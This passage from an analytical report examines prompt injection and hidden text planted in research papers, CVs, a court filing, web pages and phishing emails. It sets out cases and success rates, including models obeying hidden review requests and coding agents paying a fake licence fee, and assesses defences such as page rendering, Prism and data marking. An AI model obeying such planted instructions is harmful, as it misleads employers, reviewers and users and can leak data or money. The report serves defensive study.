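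The choice of baseline matters less when an attack has no close human equivalent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favors using marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not when AI creates a new one. If a planted instruction makes an email agent send private files to a stranger, and hardly any employee would have done so, *b* is close to zero and marginal risk nearly equals total risk. Most of the argument over baselines therefore concerns planted claims and dishonest applications, where people deceived each other long before AI.

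### Baselines that drift

A baseline can also change as AI use spreads. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. According to the paper, each new model can look safe against the second baseline while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose an employer replaces its screening system every year, and each version makes 2 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications than the last. Each annual review reports that small increase, but none reports the total, which after five years is 10 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It also cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing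 state of the art. Such a rule would have blocked the first replacement, if tests could detect so small a change.

The human baseline can also change over time. Screeners who read fewer applications get less practice, and an employer that trusts its AI system may cut back on reference checks. A later comparison with those screeners would make the AI system look better than it should, partly because of changes the system itself caused.

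A record from before the AI system arrived is a useful baseline, but it goes out of date. Applicants now use AI to write their applications, which may have changed how often they lie and how convincingly. The employer would do best to report two comparisons, one with the old record and one with what people could achieve today.

Comparing one organisation with others causes a related problem. Williams and colleagues report that six of the 13 AI companies and other organisations with published safety frameworks refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They find this unusual and say an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, so matching a competitor's weaker protections can increase the total harm.

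The same applies to document attacks. One misleading CV can work on every employer that uses the same screening product, so an employer can't treat its own risk as zero just because others already use the product. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that marginal risk has become an accepted way to justify unacceptable risks. That objection is fair when the comparison is with what everyone else is doing, but much weaker when the comparison is with a fixed date before AI, because that includes all the risk AI has added.

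### Attackers who adapt

The worked example describes the risk at a single moment, but attackers respond to what works. Murray and colleagues break the risk of a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. A change in any of these can make an assessment outdated.

If word spreads that hidden text works, 500 applicants might use it instead of 100. At the same success rate, they would cause 40 wrong decisions. The additional applicants may well be people who would never have lied to a human screener, so *b* might hardly change. If *b* stayed at 5, the marginal harm would rise from 3 to 35. An attack that at first mostly relocates harm can therefore come to cause mostly new harm, even if the technology stays the same.

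Attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose the employer installs a filter that removes all hidden text. Some applicants will go back to lying on the visible page. If visible lies fool the AI system as often as they fooled people, the number of wrong decisions falls from 8 only to *b*. The benefit of the filter is then 8 − *b*, the same as the marginal harm in the original example. If the harm has only relocated, so that *b* is 8, even a perfect filter prevents no wrong decisions overall, although it may move the lies back to the visible page, where interviewers can ask about them.

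This is a good reason to estimate *b* before spending money on a filter. But a filter could still be useful when *b* is high, because an employer may be much better at catching visible lies than hidden text.

### Harms that AI readers prevent

A machine reader can also stop attacks that would have worked on people. It can compare every date and certificate in an application, while a tired screener would check only a few. A forensic model might detect that a photograph's location data conflicts with the scene it shows. An assessment that counts only the new attacks will therefore overstate the marginal risk.

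To continue the example, suppose visible lies across all 10,000 applications would cause 40 wrong decisions with human screeners and 20 with the AI system. With the 8 from hidden text, the AI system's total is 28, which is 12 fewer than with human screeners. The AI system has introduced a new source of harm that existing controls may miss, but total harm has still fallen.

Some risk managers would accept this trade. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. This is reasonable when the harms are similar, as with wrong decisions about job applications, but much less convincing when an agent that saves staff from many small mistakes could also send the whole payroll file to a stranger.

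A favourable total also doesn't justify leaving a weakness that the organisation could easily fix. If the employer can remove hidden text without losing the AI system's other benefits, the fair comparison is between the current system and the repaired one. The 8 wrong decisions then result from the failure to repair it, regardless of what the human screeners would have done.

### A checklist for assessors

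1. What is the harm, who prepares the file, and who or what acts on it?
2. Is the claim that there is a new path, that total harm has risen or that existing controls miss the attack?
3. What would the organisation do without the machine reader, and how often does that go wrong?
4. Would the same people have tried another method, and how often would it have worked?
5. Do they use the new method instead of the old one or as well as it?
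6. Which existing controls catch sample files with planted content, and what would it cost to close the gaps?
7. What harm does the machine reader prevent, and would that benefit survive a fix?
8. What is the difference in absolute numbers, with a low and a high estimate?
9. Does the organisation have a dated baseline from before it used AI, and when will it repeat the assessment?

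## Documented cases and what they show

Documented cases show what people have tried to do to machine readers, but rarely whether it worked. Most are known because someone found planted text in a file, which proves only an attempt. Proving harm would also require evidence that a machine read the text, that the text changed its output, and that someone acted on that output.

Most of these cases have no known victim, so the verdicts in the table are about the risk. "Relocated" means people were already doing much the same to human readers or older software, and "new" means they had no comparable method.

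| Case | Intended target | What revealed it | Known effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers with hidden requests for praise | Reviewers who use AI | Searches of the papers' text, and a reader | None established | Undetermined |
| Conference organisers' trap for reviewers | Reviewers who broke a ban on AI | The organisers announced it | 795 reviews contained the planted phrases | New |
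| Hidden keywords in CVs | Screening software | A detector made for CVs | Not measured | Relocated |
| Hidden instructions in CVs | AI screening systems | The same detector | Not measured | New |
| Connecticut court filing | Any AI system that read it | Odd white space on the page | None known | New |
| Instructions in web pages | Data collectors, search assistants and agents | Large searches of the web | No confirmed victims | Relocated for promotion and some scams, new for most of the rest |
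| Instructions in phishing emails | The recipient and the recipient's AI assistant | A security company's analysis | No confirmed victims | Mostly relocated |

### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda, Peking and Columbia universities, according to an extract quoted in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

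Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similarly worded hidden prompts and found them in 18 papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, and five told the AI system to recommend acceptance. The other three listed strengths to praise and a few minor faults to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

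Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites or in published papers. Lin treats the 18 cases found as a minimum, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden text as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many publishers forbid reviewers to use AI, so by this author's account the text was meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules.

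Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as a request to review some other paper. The instructions in the preprints consistently favoured their authors. A trap also needs someone to check it, and an author whose trap worked would receive a glowing review and have little reason to report it. Lin calls the hidden text a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabricating data. Lin uses this label partly because it doesn't require proving what an author intended.

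### Whether the requests work

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 trials with instructions hidden in conference papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones.

A model can follow a hidden instruction to praise a paper without changing its verdict, because its review might have been positive anyway. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested the kind of request found in real preprints. The model still included criticism despite being told to leave it out, and it gave the paper a very high rating even without the hidden text.

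*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models already favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time. With models this lenient, most undeserved recommendations to accept would occur even without an attack.

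Hidden text can change more recommendations when the AI reviewer is strict, because a strict reviewer would otherwise accept few papers. *Invisible Text Injection* simulated medical peer review with three models. In some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The models also became worse at finding scientific flaws. The user's request can matter as much as the hidden instructions, which had no effect in Lin's tests when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

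Authors can also influence an AI reviewer with visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, ratings rose by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The changes are hard to tell from ordinary editing, and a filter for hidden text wouldn't catch them.

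The risk from the 2025 preprints is unknown. The searches couldn't show whether any reviewer gave one of the papers to an AI system, and nobody knows what these authors would have tried if they had expected only human reviewers.

### A retracted journal paper

Lin found no hidden instructions in published papers in 2025, but a case had turned up by November 2026. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper in a biomechanics journal over the hidden text. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, the authors confirmed that they had added the text to a revised manuscript. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, had raised the matter publicly.

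The text had passed the journal's checks and been published. The retraction shows that the publisher took the attempt seriously, but it isn't evidence that the text influenced a reviewer.

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found another instruction in a preprint by searching the PDF for a word that such instructions often contain. It was written in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. The journal version of the paper did not include the text, which fits Lin's warning that published papers reveal only some of the attempts.

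### A trap for reviewers

The organisers of the ICML 2026 conference, which received 24,661 papers, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. They assigned each reviewer one of two policies. One banned AI altogether, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text. The organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who had insisted on using AI.

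*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. When a review under the ban contained the phrases, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

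The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, written by 506 reviewers, and deleted them. The conference requires many authors to review other people's papers, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this rule. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers.

This trap meets Lin's test because its instruction favours nobody, and Lin recommends something similar. It is also the best evidence from outside a laboratory that planted instructions work. The hidden text reached the models, the models followed it, and reviewers submitted the result under their own names. The risk is new because a person reading the page would not have used the phrases. But including two phrases hardly conflicts with writing a review, and a model might be less likely to follow a hidden request to change its verdict.

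Agarwal and colleagues say reviewers can easily avoid being caught by the instruction placed in the PDF to detect AI-written reviews, especially since its existence was public for almost the whole review period. It mainly catches people who give the PDF to an AI system and paste the answer into the review form. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

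The trap probably missed most of the banned use. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) anonymously surveyed 1,486 reviewers and more senior committee members. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. Judging by the preferences reviewers gave beforehand, about 3,200 to 12,200 people were under the ban, so the 506 caught were roughly 4% to 16% of them. Survey respondents may not be typical, and some may have used AI only to understand a paper, which would leave no telltale phrases.

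Under the other policy, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use that it forbade, so researchers who planted requests for praise in their papers were targeting a real practice. Even so, Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes when they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to the two policies. The conference accepted about 27% of papers under each. The leniency of models in laboratory tests doesn't seem to have affected decisions, though widespread rule-breaking under both policies would have made any effect harder to detect.

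NeurIPS 2026 set a similar trap by hiding instructions in papers under review. The Transmitter reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw some of the instructions because he sometimes converts papers to Word to review them. He assumed the authors had planted them and at first rejected a paper for it, but withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise individual papers. Once organisers also plant text, a hidden instruction is no longer evidence that the author cheated.

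### Hidden text in CVs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector looks for text that a person could hardly see, then uses a language model to judge whether someone hid it to influence screening. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

In more than 90% of the CVs with hidden text, that text gave details such as skills or experience, which may or may not have been true, rather than instructions. The published percentages imply that about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction.

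Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But their manual checks also suggest that about 14% of its flags were false alarms. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that two detectors had both passed, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such CVs. The true figure could be somewhat lower than 1% or a good deal higher.

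One of the two collections of CVs goes back to 2019, before employers commonly screened applications with language models. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of the CVs contained hidden text then, presumably to influence software that matched keywords. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 but fell back to its old range, at 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, though they tested neither explanation. In the other collection, the number of CVs with hidden text kept growing because the number of applications did.

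Applicants had used hidden keywords on older software for years, so these are mostly an existing risk that has moved to newer software. The hidden instructions are a new risk, because neither the older software nor a recruiter would act on them.

Filters designed to detect planted instructions would have missed most of this hidden text. In a test on 10,000 of the CVs, two general-purpose detectors found only 5% and 7% of those with hidden text. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of the CVs it flagged contained any hidden text. hireEZ now uses the researchers' detectors, which compare what a person can see with what software extracts.

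All these figures count attempts. They don't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

### When added text changes a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job and tested how adding one sentence to some of the CVs affected the rankings. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to put the candidate first. In one version of the test all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in another half had ten years.

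The table shows the average number of places a candidate gained when nobody else in the group added the sentence.

| Model and sentence | All candidates equal | Less experienced candidate | More experienced candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

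Baxi and colleagues conclude that the tactic works less well on average when candidates differ in quality. That holds for three of the four rows, but the instruction to DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and lifted less experienced candidates by 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked the five more experienced candidates first, a less experienced one would have moved from about eighth place to near the top.

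The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it was close to zero once about 80% had added it, since the sentence no longer set anyone apart.

Real employers are far from that point. If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, a group of ten will usually contain none and almost never two. An applicant who hides text now will therefore probably have few rivals doing the same, and hidden text worked best in the experiment under those conditions.

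The sentences added in the experiment contained praise or instructions, while most of the hidden text in the hireEZ data was professional detail such as skills, so the most common practice has the least evidence about its effect. Baxi and colleagues didn't test whether visually hidden text would reach the model, and they used only two models and one job. A higher ranking may not lead to a job offer, because someone may still check the CV or interview the candidate.

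### A court filing in Connecticut

In late July 2026, a person who was suing a company and had no lawyer filed documents that contained instructions to AI systems in tiny white letters. Someone at the court noticed that two of the documents had more white space than the person's other filings, looked closer, and found the text. Koebler reports that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. But the company's lawyers, who also receive the filings, could have used AI to read them.

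The judge, Walter Spader Jr., criticised the plaintiff in a 14-page sanctions decision. He reasoned that a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and that anything meant to influence a decision should be on the record, where the other side can answer it. His reasoning applies whether or not the instructions worked or the plaintiff was serious. Spader compared the hidden text to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror during a trial.

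Spader objected to the concealment but not to litigants using AI, which can help people who can't afford a lawyer present a readable case to a court.

The plaintiff told Koebler that the text was an audit of the court's systems. On this account, the text would go unnoticed if the court didn't use AI and would expose the court if it did. But a person found it, and an AI system that followed its instructions would have produced a biased summary without necessarily revealing anything. Like the requests in the preprints, the instructions favoured their author.

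The method is new because an instruction in a filing to agree with one side would not work on a human judge. The court needed no new rule to deal with it. A person caught the instruction by looking at the page, and the court's records showed who had filed the documents.

### Instructions in web pages

Khodayari and colleagues provide the clearest measure of how common planted instructions are on the public web. In a sample of 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions they found, including those found through the two server databases.

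More than half of the instructions told AI systems to produce nonsense or other useless output. Another 1,521 promoted a product, site or person, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and 157 were meant to make the system run harmful commands. Site operators had planted about four fifths of the instructions themselves, often to obstruct software that collects their content.

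For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Gemini sorted the suspicious passages, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks and didn't use the more advanced methods researchers had published.

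Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave the percentage without totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are now more valuable targets and agents make attacks cheaper.

Both searches began with phrases typical of planted instructions. They would miss an instruction in unusual words, and they couldn't find planted claims.

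The promotional instructions are largely an old risk in a new setting, because publishers were hiding keywords from visitors for the same purpose in the 1990s. Instructions that make a model produce nonsense or run a command are new, though there is little sign they have done much damage.

Criminals have also begun to target agents that can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. When Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, four made the payment.

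The same site also tried to defraud human programmers, so some of this risk is carried over from people to agents. Zscaler's results show that the page could fool an agent, but not that any agent outside the test had paid.

The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service. Two models judged the fake site genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

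### Instructions in phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a campaign that also targeted the recipient's AI assistant. Each message had an ordinary lure for the person, a password-protected attachment, and a hidden instruction for the assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as genuine or urgent.

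The example Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant had followed the instructions.

Most of this risk would exist without an assistant, since the same lure could have worked on its own and the recipient still has to open the attachment. The hidden instruction could still add some harm, because a recipient who distrusts a stranger's email may trust their own assistant's summary of it.

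Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, asking the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Criminals already send such requests directly to employees, and a call to the supplier would expose the fraud either way.

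## Controls suited to two readers

Hashes, signatures and reviews cover the file or the displayed page, but not the text the model receives. If a small addition to these controls covers that text too, organisations can manage the risk much as they did before, which supports the argument that the risk has only moved. If documents that pass every check still cause harm, that supports the argument that the risk is new.

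### Giving the model the page

The most direct repair is to render the file and give the model page images instead of extracted text, so it would read the budget total as $1,000. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatches in PDFs, provided the service does it consistently. Gemini's web chat apparently stopped using page images for the longest PDFs they tried, and it did not tell the user.

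Converting documents to images can also make models less likely to obey instructions that people can see. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) drew every document and tool result as black text on a white background before passing it to the model, and left the user's request as ordinary text. They reason that training teaches models to follow typed instructions but mostly to describe images. When they gave six models two harmless, conflicting instructions, one typed and one in a picture, every model followed the typed one at least twice as often.

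They then pooled attacks from two automated methods with attacks that seven experts had spent 144 hours devising, and replayed them all against agents doing banking tasks. The table shows the share of 45 test cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Document as text | Document as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
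| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The benefit was large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost absent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and it may fade. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, image-based attacks succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Vendors could unintentionally cause the same change by training agents to work from screenshots.

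This method draws whatever text the application already has, so on its own it would show the model the figure 1,000,000 in clear black type. Correcting the total as well requires rendering the original file.

The benefit also depends on what the planted instruction asks for. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models the same 191 documents as text and as page images. With images, every model was less likely to follow an instruction to add a line to its answer or change the answer's format. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, still replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase 78% of the time, compared with 99% for text. When the attacker could try eight wordings, images gave Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite little more protection than text, even against the two milder instructions.

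Some applications read the page image with character recognition and pass the resulting text to the model. This keeps out hidden text but protects much less against visible instructions than giving the model the image itself. In a test of the two milder instructions, Qwen followed them 71% of the time when given the original text, 42% when given text recovered from the image, and 1% when given the image.

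Page images cost more to process than extracted text. Li puts the cost of text extraction at roughly a hundredth of the cost of rendering a document and having a model read it. An agent's total bill rises by a smaller factor, because much of what it processes is standing instructions and tool descriptions. In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, the bill at most doubled.

Using images can also make a model's work worse. Three models did almost as well with images as with text on customer-service tasks, but two of them solved 9 or 10 percentage points fewer programming tasks, where one misread character can spoil an edit. Misreading is probably also a risk with account numbers and contract references. Qwen's score fell by 38% on questions that required combining two passages, though most of the other models Liu and colleagues tested lost little or nothing.

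Rendering can't help when the document is already a picture, such as a scan with a false diagnosis in the corner.

### Rebuilding the human view from the file

Li proposes a tool called *Prism*, which works out what Word or Excel would display without drawing the page. Office files contain most of the rules needed for this, including which passages are hidden and how each number should appear. Prism takes the file and produces replacement text for the model in four steps:

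1. It collects every piece of text, including footers, footnotes and text boxes.
2. It removes whatever the normal view hides.
3. It applies the display formats, so that 1,000,000 becomes 1,000.
4. It puts the pieces in order and joins them.

Some of the rules depend on context. Prism removes white text from a white page but keeps it on a coloured one, and includes a footer only if the document uses it.

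The file doesn't fully determine where everything appears, especially on slides. When a position is unclear, Prism renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a model transcribes the two images. Prism uses the order in the transcriptions if they agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ. For example, it would mark "the contract is not valid" as ambiguous if the floating "not" appeared in different places.

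Rendering alone would not have been a safe substitute for Excel, because one of the two programs misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet. Prism therefore takes figures from the file's own rules and uses rendering only for layout. A manager who previewed the budget in the program that misread the format might not have seen $1,000 either.

Prism restored the human view for all five of Li's attack files and for the 28 generated later. Ordinary extraction had misled three models on all 28, but none of them gave a misleading answer from Prism's text. The rendering step also recovered the right order on all 14 test slides that had only one sensible order. But Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and the 28 files reuse four known mechanisms, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that Prism would work against a new mechanism.

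The fast part of Prism does not yet cover PowerPoint text or some parts of a spreadsheet, such as charts. In a separate test, it missed text too small to see, and Li has not tried the rendering step on such text. Visible words on the page might also mislead the model that transcribes the images, a problem Li leaves to future work.

Prism makes the two readers agree on the total, but it can't establish that $1,000 is the right budget.

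### Comparing the two views

An organisation that can't replace its extractor can check it with Prism's second mode, which compares the extractor's output with Prism's own reconstruction and reports hidden text, missing text, changed values and changed order. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), and several of those contained a real mismatch, such as text outside the visible slide. To avoid flagging ordinary slides, this mode ignores some changes in order, so it can miss a reversal like the one in the indemnity clause.

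For PDFs, Liu and Ming built a scanner that searches a file for structures that can make the page and the extracted text differ, such as replacement text or incomplete fonts, and gives each finding a confidence level. It caught all 25 kinds of mismatch, but the test used files they had designed it to catch. Among 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, it reported replaced text in 0.46% and hidden text in 0.48%. Because its font warnings are so common in academic papers, Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose files for a fuller comparison, not to block them.

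| Method | Files | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, display rules only | Word and Excel | 0.0005 seconds |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | PDF | Under 0.3 seconds |
| Prism, rendering step | Office files whose layout needs it | About 12 seconds |
| Rendering and character recognition | PDF | Over 20 seconds |

The researchers used different computers and files, but that can't explain such a large gap between reading a file's structure and rendering its pages. Li estimates that only about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents need rendering, but 99% of presentations do.

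Filters that recognise only particular ways of hiding text miss many others. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with a built-in safety filter, blocked three of the 11 kinds of hidden text that Liu and Ming tried. The service behind Kimi K2.6 removed many hidden passages in one of their tests, but in another it let through text hidden in the same ways. Murray's PhantomLint compares text with the page however the text was hidden, but it checks only passages that resemble instructions.

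A detector also has to examine the same version of the document as the model. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that reads only the embedded text may miss instructions in the page image, while one that reads only the image may miss hidden text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a benchmark with 38,675 pairs of web pages. It presents each page in several forms, including its code and a screenshot, because converting a page can remove or alter a planted instruction.

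Screenshots seem particularly hard to check for attacks. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a detector for this that takes 1.81 seconds and reaches an F1 score of 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.71 when asked to do the same job.

### Approving the text as well as the page

A reviewer who never sees the extracted text can approve only what appears on the page. A company could instead extract the text once, when the manager reviews the file, and highlight every difference from the page. The manager would see 1,000,000 beside $1,000 and could ask which was right.

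The company would extend its existing controls to the text extracted from a document. On approval, it would record a hash of that text as well as of the file, and its AI system would accept only text that matched. If a vendor later updated the extractor and the text changed, it would no longer match, and someone would have to review it again.

The record would also help an investigator who needs to know what the model read. David C recommends keeping enough information to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries to get an instruction right, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

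It is unclear how well this would work with real reviewers. Li and Liu and Ming tested extractors and models, not the people who approve files. A manager who has no time to read a 200-page contract won't read it twice, so the system would have to show only the differences. Most presentations contain speaker notes, and a reviewer who sees warnings about harmless content on nearly every file may stop paying attention.

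A coding agent that writes its own script can read parts of the file that nobody approved. Li recommends Prism's checking mode for such agents because it doesn't change their access to the file. A stricter company could give the agent only the approved text, but the agent would then lose the access that allowed Antigravity to discover the mismatch in the budget spreadsheet.

### Marking the document as data

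A document can match its extracted text exactly and still contain an instruction that the model obeys. One control is to mark the document as material to assess and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this for CVs and a benchmark to test it.

The tool first removes text that a browser wouldn't display. It then deletes invisible characters, converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones and blanks out phrases that resemble instructions to a model. It puts the remaining text in a marked block, which the employer's instructions describe as untrusted, and removes any imitation of the markers from the CV so that an applicant can't end the block early. A separate detector gives each CV a risk score for a human reviewer.

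Barach tested the tool on 104 invented CVs, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows how often the instruction changed the screening result.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out instruction-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing text that a browser wouldn't display | 33.3% |
| All the filters, without the marked block | 16.7% |
| Marked block, without any filters | 0% |
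| Everything | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design of the test. Barach used a simple program instead of a language model, and the program obeys instructions outside the marked block but never those inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes obey instructions inside the block, but argues that the block should still do better than the filters. That isn't certain, because if a real model obeyed a fifth of those instructions, the block alone would do worse than the filters did here.

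The detection results don't depend on that assumption. The detector found 68 of the 72 planted instructions and wrongly flagged none of the 32 clean CVs. The four it missed were all visible to a recruiter who opened the CV. An applicant who rewords an instruction to avoid the detector therefore also risks a person seeing it, though that risk is small if nobody opens the file.

Filters have also let many attacks through in tests on real models. Zhang and colleagues tested three published filters on three models, using attacks that succeeded 71% to 88% of the time with no defence. The best filter reduced the success rate to between 12.5% and 32.1%, and the other two left it at 59% or higher. Page images reduced it to 3.6%, but this comparison favours images because nobody had adapted the attacks to them. In the banking tests, where attackers could adapt, images left GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6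 far more exposed.

Marking a document as data doesn't protect against planted claims, and most hidden text in real CVs lists skills and experience, not instructions. ResumeShield removes hidden claims but leaves the employer to check for visible lies. It doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files.

### Limiting what the model can do

David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model, because ordinary software can enforce them even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. He repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's material should have only the permissions that person would have. For example, an assistant shouldn't be able to make payments while it reads a stranger's email, because the company wouldn't let a stranger make payments by email.

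He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction. He is also wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

The rule is harder to apply when a document has several authors. A manager may send a budget that came from a contractor, and a colleague's email may quote an outsider's. The cautious choice is to give the model only the permissions of the least trusted author, but an assistant that can't file or send anything while it reads outside email is much less useful. Zhang and colleagues note that more elaborate designs, which control where information can flow, sometimes offer provable guarantees but take a lot of work to build.

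Restricting an assistant's tools doesn't stop a document from manipulating its answer, so a company still needs to call the supplier before paying an invoice that the assistant has described as genuine.

### What the additions leave in place

The remedies reach some kinds of planted content much better than others.

| Planted content | Available controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A claim or instruction that people can't see on the page | Display rules, page images, comparison of the two views, approval of the text | Mechanisms the check doesn't cover, and files that different programs display differently |
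| An instruction in plain view | Human review, page images, marking, limits on tools | Some obedience, especially when nobody reviews the file |
| A false claim in plain view | Reference checks, calls to suppliers, comparison with other evidence | Much the same risk as with a human reader |

The relocation view is most convincing for the first row. Applying a number format takes a fraction of a millisecond, and hashing the extracted text is no harder than hashing the file. If controls this easy and familiar can deal with most of these attacks, machine reading has exposed a gap in document handling that organisations know how to close.

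They have not closed it yet, though, and many can't do so alone. A company that uploads files to a commercial assistant doesn't control the vendor's extractor, so it has to wait for the vendor or prepare the text itself and upload only that. Liu and Ming also warn that the next extractor can reintroduce a mismatch that was fixed in the last one. They want services to decide which differences between page and text are legitimate and block the rest. Until services do that, the attacks get past existing controls, as the new-risk argument holds.

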